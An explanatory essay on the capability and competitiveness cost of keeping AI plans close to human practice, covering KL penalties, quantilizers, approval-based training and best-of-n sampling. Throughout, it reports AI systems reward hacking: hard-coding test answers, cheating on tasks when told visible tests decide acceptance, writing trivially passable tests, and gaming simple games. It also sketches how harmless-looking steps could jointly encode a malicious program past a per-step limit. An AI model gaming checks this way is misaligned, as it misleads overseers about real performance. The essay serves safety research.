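# The competitiveness cost of restricting AI to human-familiar plans

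## What does it mean to keep an AI's plans familiar to humans?

A plan is a sequence of actions that an AI system takes or proposes to reach a goal. One way to make a capable system safer is to restrict it to human-familiar plans, which are plans that people would plausibly produce themselves or would recognise as good before seeing the results. Conservatism is a general name for any rule of this sort. People can predict and check what they understand, so a conservative AI should cause fewer harmful surprises. It will also miss some good plans that nobody would have thought of or approved. If that loss is large, developers who restrict their systems this way may fall behind those who don't.

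### Rewards and reward hacking

The systems at issue learn at least partly by reinforcement learning. The system takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. It does this by changing the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action the system could take in a given situation. A language model's actions are pieces of text, or commands to a computer when the model works as an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts rewards that arrive later, which is how it produces long plans. An action that earns nothing by itself becomes more likely if it sets up a large reward ten steps later.

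Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a "gold" reward, which captures a user's preferences perfectly, from a proxy reward, the approximation designers usually have to use. The gold reward is more often called the true reward. Proxies come from human ratings, the judgments of other AI models, or automatic checks such as a test suite. Researchers call a reward based on automatic checks a verifiable reward.

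Suppose a company trains a model to write working programs by rewarding it whenever a program passes the tests. A user asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the only test checks that 5 and 2 give 7. The model can write a function that adds, or one that returns 7 whatever the input. Both earn the full reward, but the second is useless. Writing it is an example of reward hacking, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Language models do write hard-coded answers like this to pass tests, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists this behavior alongside an older example, in which an agent in a racing game spun in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

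How often this happens depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

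These figures cover only detected cheating. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, which means noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward function so that the behaviour no longer earns reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that patching fails once the system's strategies are too strange for anyone to tell good from bad. They compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Some safety research tries to widen that area, while conservatism restricts the AI to strategies already within it.

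There is also a statistical reason to keep plans familiar, since a proxy reward built from human judgments of familiar work is most reliable on that kind of work. Early in training, a rising proxy reward usually means better work. Under stronger optimisation, the policy drifts towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

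### Plans people would produce, and plans people would endorse

Keeping an AI's plans "familiar" can mean either keeping them close to what people would do or limiting them to what people would approve beforehand.

The simplest way to keep an AI's plans familiar to humans is to train it only to imitate records of human text or actions. Imitation alone does little to make a model much better than the people it copies. Developers therefore tend to use the imitator as a base policy and train further from there, with a penalty for departing from it. This is usually a KL penalty, which grows with the distance between the trained policy and the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that all the cutting-edge language models of the time were trained this way, with a text predictor as the base. They also accepted that the approach limits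 the upside of reinforcement learning, since it gives up the optimal policy.

A quantilizer achieves something similar by a different method. It starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those a person might follow, ranks them by how well it expects them to turn out, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q at 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in 2015 and proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do relative to its base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer. An unrestricted optimiser might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. Hardly any human researcher would try that, so the plan is rarely among those the quantilizer chooses from. MIRI acknowledged that such an agent is also less likely to find extraordinary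 strategies of any kind, which reduces the benefits along with the risks.

Approval-based training restricts the AI differently, by rewarding each step according to how good an overseer expects it to be rather than how things actually turn out. The overseer may be a person, a team or another model. Google DeepMind published one form of this training, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), in January 2025.

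One restriction can allow a plan that the other rules out, because people may endorse a plan that they would be very unlikely to produce. Suppose a city asks an AI to shorten the wait for an ambulance. The records of its human planners are full of requests for more vehicles and new stations. The AI proposes to leave the stations nearly empty and park the crews at supermarkets and petrol stations, moving them every hour towards where the next calls are most likely. If the city's planners would come up with this once in 10,000 attempts, a model that stays close to their practice will almost never suggest it. Yet a planner who reads the proposal can follow the reasoning, check it against last year's calls and approve it before any ambulance moves.

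The reverse also happens. Drivers speed and officials skip required steps, so an AI that faithfully imitates people will sometimes do things those same people would reject if asked.

Some good plans fail both tests. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood that it was brilliant only after the game, but an overseer in approval-based training has to judge a move before the results are in. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with their own method.

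How many plans an overseer can approve depends on what the overseer has to judge. In the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task by themselves. The ambulance plan could fail this test if no human dispatcher could manage the hourly moves. The researchers prefer a looser version because people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise and execute one. In that version, the overseer estimates how useful the action is, given that the AI will continue the task. An overseer could also hand this estimate to a research team or a prediction market. That would allow more plans, but the forecasters might endorse whatever earns a high reward, including a hack.

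So approval should permit more plans than imitation does wherever plans are much easier to judge than to invent. A mathematician can often check a proof that they could never have found, but a board of directors seems less likely to be able to check a ten-year business strategy that way.

### Measuring the distance from human practice

The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, the statisticians who introduced it) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each action, divide the probability under the trained policy by the probability under the base policy, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the trained policy takes each action. With π for the trained policy and β for the base policy:

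KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / β(a)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In the ambulance example, the base policy gives the unusual plan a probability of 1 in 10,000. A trained policy that always chooses this plan has a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. If it chooses the plan half the time and otherwise behaves like the planners, the figure drops to about 3.9 nats. A policy that gives up half of what the planners do, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Dropping human habits therefore adds much less to the KL divergence than taking up rare ones, and the divergence is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the base policy never would.

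Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who watches the actions and tries to tell which of the two policies produced them. The divergence is the evidence the observer can expect to gather when the trained policy is acting. At 9.2 nats, that evidence favours the trained policy by 10,000 to 1.

The penalties for each step add up over a plan. Ten steps that the base policy would each take one time in ten total about 23 nats, though no single step would look unusual.

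Developers can turn the measure into a rule in two ways. A KL budget caps the total divergence. A KL penalty subtracts the divergence, multiplied by some number λ, from the proxy reward. The best policy under a penalty is the base policy with each action's probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The effect of an error in the proxy therefore depends heavily on λ. If the proxy overrates a bad action by one point, the error multiplies the weight on that action by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that, in general, the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

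As Farquhar and colleagues object, a KL figure has no direct connection with how dangerous a policy is or how hard it is to supervise. An odd turn of phrase can add as many nats as an odd command that wipes a disk. The figure doesn't measure approval either, so the ambulance plan comes to 9.2 nats whether or not the planners would like it.

### What conservatism can cost

The capability cost of a safety restriction is the true performance a model loses because of it. Many writers call this an alignment tax, although that phrase often includes money and time. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests expressing the lost performance as extra computing. If the safer model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt to match the less safe one, the tax is 100%.

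Whether a cost matters depends on the competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a system can keep up with its rivals.

A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer such measures and spread more widely. Leike counts DALL·E 2's measures as a performance tax, but grants that the products differed in other ways that could explain the difference in adoption.

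Cost-competitiveness concerns how expensive the system is to build and run. An approval-trained model might match its rivals on every task and still lose to them because its developer had to pay specialists to judge thousands of individual steps.

A system is date-competitive if it is ready at most slightly later than the alternatives. Leike says that OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, and that this fell to about three months once the company could reuse its data and code. In some races even three months would be too long. Kokotajlo imagines one in which the first sufficiently capable AI gains a decisive lead, so a project whose system is twice as good at half the price loses because it needs another 100 days.

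A KL penalty adds little expense to training that is going to happen anyway, so it should reduce competitiveness mainly by lowering performance. Approval-based training can reduce competitiveness on all three counts. The effect of a restriction may also range from harmless to ruinous depending on the market. Kokotajlo makes this point about AI systems designed to avoid large effects on the world, which would be poor advisers in a struggle between great powers but might do perfectly well in an ordinary economy.

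The cost can even be negative. On average, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, this compares a model with alignment training to one without it. Measuring the capability cost of conservatism would require comparing InstructGPT with a model given the same training but a looser tie to the base policy.

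The competitiveness cost is hard to measure because the most readily available measure is the proxy reward. A conservative system will nearly always score lower on it, since the restriction rules out hacks along with everything else that is unfamiliar, but a lower proxy reward doesn't necessarily mean a lower true reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA-trained model but did worse on a separate set of good tests that neither had seen, so comparing only the training scores would have made MONA's improvement look like a capability loss.

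In Go, the proxy and the true reward are the same because the rules determine who has won, so a drop in score is a real loss. Success is less clear-cut in most work that people want from an AI, and there an estimate of how much capability is lost is only as accurate as its independent measure of true performance.

Researchers disagree about how much conservatism reduces true performance. They also disagree about whether the most valuable plans are close to human practice or far outside it, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was. They disagree, too, about whether developers under competitive pressure will accept the loss or loosen the restriction just as their systems become capable enough to need it.

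## How much can be gained without leaving human practice?

If an AI must stay close to the plans people would produce, probability theory limits both how much better than people it can do and how much more harm it can cause. These limits depend on the plans people would produce rather than the plans they would approve.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer keeps the best-scoring plans until their base probabilities add up to q, then picks among them at random, in proportion to those probabilities. The new probabilities must add up to one, so each surviving plan becomes 1/q times likelier than before. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets a little less.) With β(a) for the base probability of plan a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's:

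Q(a) ≤ β(a) / q

Now give every plan a harm c(a), which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives Jessica Taylor's theorem:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ β(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of following the base distribution. In MIRI's figures, choosing from the top 10% of plans leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% leads to at most 100 times. Designers don't need to know what c is, so the limit covers even kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, which is most of the method's appeal.

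No other rule with the same protection has a higher average score than a quantilizer. If an agent made even one plan more than 1/q times likelier, and all the harm lay in that plan, the agent would exceed the limit on expected harm. Protection against every possible harm therefore requires capping every plan's probability. Under that cap, an agent gets the highest average score by raising the probabilities of the best plans to the cap and giving the others zero probability, which is what a quantilizer does.

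The factor of 1/q is a worst case, reached only if all the harm in the base distribution lies among the plans that the quantilizer keeps. If harm is independent of the score, the quantilizer causes as much harm on average as people do. Reward hacking brings the result closer to the worst case, because a hack is a bad plan with a high score.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) argues that quantilizing helps most when good high-scoring options far outnumber corrupt ones. If 1,000 options score near the top and 10 of them do so only because of a faulty sensor, a maximiser may pick one of the 10, while a random choice among the 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The paper also proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the errors could take any form, every policy's worst case would be at least half as bad as that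 of the worst possible policy.

### What the top 1% is worth

Taylor's theorem limits the harm, but the benefit depends on how much plans differ in value. Suppose that in the city that wants shorter ambulance waits, the planners' proposals would save an average of 30 seconds per call, with a standard deviation (σ) of 20 seconds. Suppose also that the savings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the AI can predict them accurately.

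| Plans kept | Average gain over the planners | Average time saved per call | Limit on expected harm | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (imitation) | 0 | 30 seconds | 1 times | 0 nats |
| Top 10% | 1.76σ | 65 seconds | 10 times | 2.3 nats |
| Top 1% | 2.67σ | 83 seconds | 100 times | 4.6 nats |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37σ | 97 seconds | 1,000 times | 6.9 nats |
| Top one in a million | 4.95σ | 129 seconds | 1,000,000 times | 13.8 nats |

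Mild selection gets most of the benefit in this example. Moving from imitation to the top 10% saves another 35 seconds, the next tenfold cut saves 18 more, and the one after that saves only 14. Each step raises the limit on harm tenfold. If one in 1,000 of the planners' own proposals would cause a death that doesn't show up in the travel times, the guarantee allows 0.01 expected deaths at the top 10%, 0.1 at the top 1%, and one at the top 0.1%, where selection is strong and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

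The best q depends on how much harm the score leaves out. According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, a quantilizer can guarantee a true value equal to its average score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden loss in the base distribution. In the ambulance example, if k is 0.01σ, keeping about the top 3% of plans gives the best guarantee, about 1.9σ above the planners' average score. If k is 0.1σ, keeping roughly the top fifth is best, and the guarantee falls to 0.9σ. In both cases, an AI able to find plans at 5σ would have to reject them, because nobody could guarantee their true value.

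### How much a nat buys

A KL penalty drops no plan outright. It reweights them all by the exponential rule from the previous section, which for a proxy reward r(a) and a penalty of strength λ makes π*(a) proportional to β(a) · e^(r(a)/λ). If the rewards follow a normal distribution, this reweighting slides the whole bell curve upwards by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their centres, with the distance measured in standard deviations. Solving for the distance gives the average gain:

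gain = σ√(2·KL)

The first nat buys 1.41σ, the second adds 0.59σ and the tenth adds only 0.23σ. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that no training algorithm can beat this figure, as long as extreme rewards are no more common under the base policy than under a normal distribution. A better algorithm can only get closer to this ceiling, and raising it requires a base policy whose outputs vary more in quality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) applies the same square-root ceiling to improvements in the true reward.

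*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows, without assuming a bell curve, that the largest possible gain is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the trained policy and the base in both directions. A developer can estimate both the gain and the divergence from the base model's outputs alone, usually with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Before training anything, the developer could therefore work out roughly how much reward a KL limit would sacrifice. The estimate only applies to a reward the developer can compute, which is normally the proxy.

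A quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), because every plan it keeps is 1/q times likelier than before. Keeping the top 1% of plans gives a divergence of 4.6 nats and a gain of 2.67σ. The best possible policy with the same divergence gains 3.03σ, so the quantilizer's gain is about an eighth smaller.

In return, the quantilizer limits disasters much more firmly. If the base policy would choose a catastrophic plan once in a million times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000. A policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could choose it 38% of the time if the proxy rated it highly enough, since the budget restricts only an average over everything the policy does. Some simpler mixtures of reward and imitation are worse still. As *when to use quantilization* points out, an agent that picks the single plan with the best reward, after a deduction for being improbable, tends to settle on one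 fixed plan, which leaves its hidden loss without a limit.

### The price of searching

The obvious way to find a plan in the top 1% is to draw n plans from the base policy, score them and keep the best, which is called best-of-n sampling. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely to be chosen as under the base policy. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. In the normal example its average gain is 2.51σ, slightly less than the quantilizer's, because sometimes none of the 100 draws is very good.

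Mroueh proved that best-of-n diverges from the original policy by at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 3.6 nats for 100 draws. The actual divergence can be far lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a policy with only two possible answers, both equally likely, for which the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples the system draws. After a few draws the better answer has almost certainly turned up, so further draws change little.

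The cost of the search grows as 1/q. If drafting and scoring one plan costs a cent, best-of-100 costs a dollar and best-of-a-million costs $10,000. Spending $10,000 might be worthwhile for a city's ambulance service but not for a chatbot's reply. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that best-of-n came close to the theoretical ceiling throughout its experiments. At the largest divergences, however, this took almost 10,000 samples per prompt, which the paper describes as impractical for deployment.

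### When a few plans are worth far more than the rest

So far we have assumed that very good plans are only moderately better than good ones. But in many fields, such as venture capital, outcomes are heavy-tailed, which means extreme values are common enough that a few successes account for most of the value.

Suppose the value of plans has a heavy tail, so that the chance of a plan being worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The average plan is then worth 2. The top 1% are worth 20 on average, the top 0.1% are worth 63, and the top one in a million are worth 2,000. A quantilizer set at 1% gets ten times the human average, which is far more impressive than the 2.67 standard deviations it gains on a bell curve. But it also forgoes far more, because the top one in a million plans are worth a hundred times as much as the top 1%.

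Heavy tails also make a KL budget almost meaningless. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally choosing a plan with an enormous reward. In the example above, plans worth more than a million turn up once in a trillion draws. A policy that chooses one of them once in 100,000 times adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats.

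If the heavy tail is in the proxy's errors, the policy earns unlimited proxy reward while its true performance stays no better than the base policy's. Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a system that picks at random among plans scoring above some threshold. When the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to that of an ordinary plan. But if the errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening a KL penalty can raise true value without limit.

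Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models to see which case applies. One scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best find 1% of the time would have required 13 nats for a gain of 0.026 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they are weaker evidence about rewards drawn from the outside world, such as profits or numbers of readers, where heavy tails are common. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors are not independent of true value.

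### Long plans

An agent can apply the restriction to each step or to the plan as a whole. If it quantilizes at 1% on each of ten steps, each step is at most 100 times as likely as under the base policy, but the full sequence can be 100¹⁰ times as likely, which makes the guarantee on the sequence useless. Quantilizing once over whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 100 but loses most of the gain.

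If the steps of a plan contribute independently and equally to its total value, choosing from the top 1% at each of ten steps gains 26.7 times the standard deviation of a single step. Choosing from the top 1% of whole ten-step plans gains only 1/√10 as much, or about 32%, because good and bad steps partly cancel out, which leaves the total with a standard deviation only √10 times that of a single step. The share falls to 10% for 100 steps and 1% for 10,000. Similarly, a total KL budget has to grow in proportion to the plan's length to keep the same advantage at every step.

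This matters a lot for AI agents, whose tasks can run to thousands of steps. A strict guarantee also permits little improvement over human performance. For example, a chess program that quantilizes whole games at 1% plays about as well as the person it imitates does in their best game out of a hundred.

If harms simply add up across steps, restricting each step separately keeps the total expected harm to at most 1/q times the base policy's, however long the plan. This bound can fail when harm depends on a combination of steps. For example, suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy is a coin toss. Whatever the program does, no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base policy. But if another computer stores the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the file as software, a million individually unremarkable trades could encode a malicious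 program that coin tosses would almost certainly never produce.

### Carey's experiments

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three small games in which the proxy reward differs from the true reward. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to stay upright and travel forwards, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary score, while the true reward deducts points for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever.

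Carey had records of people making 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the attempts with the highest proxy rewards, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared them, over five random seeds, with a network that imitated every attempt and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy.

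The reinforcement learning agents hacked all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every game. In Hopper, the top-1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

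Video Pinball was, in theory, the most favourable case. Carey showed that quantilizing offers the best guarantee when the part of the true reward missing from the proxy has an upper limit. In Video Pinball it does, because the missing part can only be a penalty. If the missing part can be hugely positive or negative, only pure imitation has any guarantee. People's plans may then look harmless on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

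A shortage of data may explain some of the mismatch. The top 1% of the records is about 38 attempts in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball. Carey also notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, which a trained network only approximates. The networks were tiny and the games simple, so the results provide little evidence about current language models. They do show that training on the best human attempts doesn't necessarily produce better results than the average human attempt.

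### Can a quantilizer compete?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers asking a language model how a good person would carry out a task, sampling 1/q answers and returning the best. It argues that a developer would probably do better to spend the money on a bigger model trained for longer. Sampling takes 1/q times as much compute as producing a single answer, but picking the best applies only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or 6.6 bits for 100 samples. Lowering q would also make the system less safe, because rarer outputs include the work of people far more capable than any now alive and, worse, text that imitates a deceptive AI.

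A commenter replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models at all. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off between safety and selection to matter little, and worries more that the training data may not be safe. The commenter concedes that the performance penalty looks important, but suggests training a second "student" model on the filtered answers.

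Training a student model on the best of every 100 samples would reduce the compute needed to answer each request, because the developer would do the extra sampling only during training. It wouldn't raise the ceiling on performance, since the student is learning to reproduce the top 1% of the original model's answers. Filtering the student's own answers and training again would go further, but each round multiplies how much likelier a plan can become, so two rounds at 1% could make some plans 10,000 times likelier than in the original model. A developer can also train a bigger model and then sample from it 100 times, so the objection about bigger models is weaker than it looks. Even so, each extra standard deviation requires far more samples than the last.

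Another argument against quantilizers is that they are roughly equivalent to optimisers with a narrow output channel. An optimiser that may send only n bits can choose among about 2ⁿ plans. If that many plans are drawn from the base distribution and numbered, one of them will probably be in the top 1/2ⁿ, so the optimiser can match a quantilizer by sending that plan's number. Conversely, if the base distribution favours short descriptions, any plan that takes only n bits to describe is common enough for a quantilizer of about that strength to find it. On this argument, a 1% quantilizer is roughly a perfect optimiser that may send 6.6 bits. The conclusion is that MIRI's researchers should give up on quantilizers too, since they had already lost faith in controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs.

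This seems right as a measure of strength, and it shows how little selection a strict quantilizer does. The conclusion about safety depends on the base distribution. If that distribution favors short plans, "Write a program that pursues this goal without limit" is dangerously common because it is short. The same plan would be rare in a distribution of what city planners propose for an ambulance service.

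Chess engines beat people partly by playing moves that many people consider bad. An engine limited to moves that people recognise as good might still beat every human player. But people can be right that a move is good and wrong about the reason. Because engines see so much further ahead, people may misunderstand a large share of the moves that both they and the engine rate highly. A quantilizer that chooses among natural-looking moves could then still steer the game somewhere its users didn't foresee, which would be a worry if it were running a company instead of playing chess.

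One response is to have the AI plan only a few moves ahead and score the resulting position by how good it looks to the user. The AI would repeatedly look for positions that the user would need luck to reach alone. It should play much better than the user without pursuing a distant goal of its own. Even people who favour this design say it would play worse than an engine that simply tries to win, and so might not be competitive with an unrestricted AI, but they hope it would be good enough.

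Google DeepMind was more dismissive in its 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of advanced AI. It considered quantilizers and satisficers (which accept the first plan above some threshold), and expected both to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile safety measures, since they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The calculations for long plans support this. A fixed q restricts harmless decisions as much as dangerous ones, and a guarantee on a whole plan of thousands of steps leaves almost no room for improvement.

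Taylor's own proposal includes a partial answer, a "targeted-impact" quantilizer that limits the AI's impact only within a chosen domain. MIRI's summary says that this might capture more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional increase in harm. However, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* found no difference between the targeted version and the ordinary algorithm, and suspected a misunderstanding. DeepMind's verdict was also a forecast. It acknowledged that most methods of limiting optimisation were untested in frontier systems, with the notable exception of training with a short optimisation horizon and human approval.

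## What have KL penalties cost in training language models?

Few developers have trained the same model with and without a KL penalty and published how its true performance changed. But several have explained why they dropped it, and a few experiments provide figures.

### Training on human feedback

KL penalties became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers the reward model scores highly. Most of the answers people compared came from the base policy or a similar policy, so the reward model is least reliable on answers the base policy would rarely give.

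Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can move from its starting point before the true reward falls, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies. As the KL divergence grew, the true reward rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

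For best-of-n sampling, with d for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted this curve:

true reward = d(α − γd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and γ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2γ) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. A policy at half the peak distance has a quarter of the KL divergence and three-quarters of the maximum gain. The curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − γ ln d), also rises and then falls, but it falls more slowly.

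A penalty therefore loses some true reward if it stops the policy short of the peak, but saves some if it keeps the policy from going far past it. When Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths, the true reward at any given divergence was about the same as without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early, so a developer who could see the true reward would have gained nothing from it. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

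Later experiments found more benefit from KL penalties. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family to follow general instructions. They tuned the strength of the penalty and stopped every run early, including those without a penalty. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44% of the time without a penalty and 53% with one, so the penalty helped beyond what early stopping achieved.

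The gap can be far wider. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and had a larger model compare its summaries with human ones. With a KL penalty, the model won 40.2% of the comparisons and ended up 9 nats from the base policy. Without one, it won 7.2% and ended up 193 nats away.

A penalty can also be too strong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising the penalty on a similar summarising task kept the policy near its starting point and reduced its exploration of kinds of answers that the base policy seldom gives. The highest true reward in these experiments came at a moderate distance from the starting point, with a method that blocks only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable.

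### Why developers dropped the penalty

The argument for staying close to the base policy is weaker when the reward comes from an automatic check. A program that compares a model's final answer with the correct one is just as accurate when the model's reasoning looks unusual. In 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, removed the KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open training system that dropped the KL penalty. The developers considered the penalty unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Their system raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for a simpler version of the training. They attribute all 20 points to other changes, so the result gives no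 estimate of the penalty's effect on performance.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes the argument about automatic checks explicitly, and adds that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation and might improve performance. But all of its experiments left the penalty out, so they can't show how performance compares with and without it.

NAVER, a South Korean technology company, ran a comparison in early experiments but published no figures. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) reports that the KL penalty discouraged the model from exploring and added a lot of computation. NAVER removed the penalty when training with verifiable rewards. When training with human feedback, it kept a fairly strong penalty of 0.1, giving up some exploration for stability.

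Other reports are similarly brief. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty released the model's full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing it as common practice and reports no resulting instability or over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the models trained without the penalty, and Moonshot AI's Kimi among those whose developers kept it for stability. DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by domain when training its V3.2 model, using little or none in some domains, such as mathematics.

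These reports show what developers came to believe, but they are weak evidence of how much the penalty hurts training. The developers were changing several parts of their systems at once, and a developer who likes the results of training without the penalty has little reason to do an expensive second run with it. The reports also come mostly from companies and institutes that release their models openly, and the makers of the strongest closed models publish much less about how they train them.

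The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that isolated the penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a penalty of 0.001, and the run was then continued both with and without it. With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, so even this small penalty was pulling the policy back to where it had started.

### Exploration and computing are different costs

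The developers give two reasons for removing the penalty: it can stop a model from finding better answers, and it can slow each training step. Only the first concerns capability, and more money may not fix it, whereas a developer can pay for the extra training time.

To calculate the KL penalty, a developer keeps a frozen copy of the base policy and runs it on every answer the model produces during training. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the copy takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. Running a frozen model on finished answers takes roughly a third of the computation of an update, so it would probably add well under 1% to the time for each step. The share could be higher in a system that generates answers more efficiently, but the overhead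 hardly looks decisive.

Lost exploration is harder to measure, partly because training can reduce exploration even without a KL penalty. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words that often begin a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. Ordinary training without enough protection for these words gradually eliminated their less likely uses, and performance stopped improving and then collapsed.

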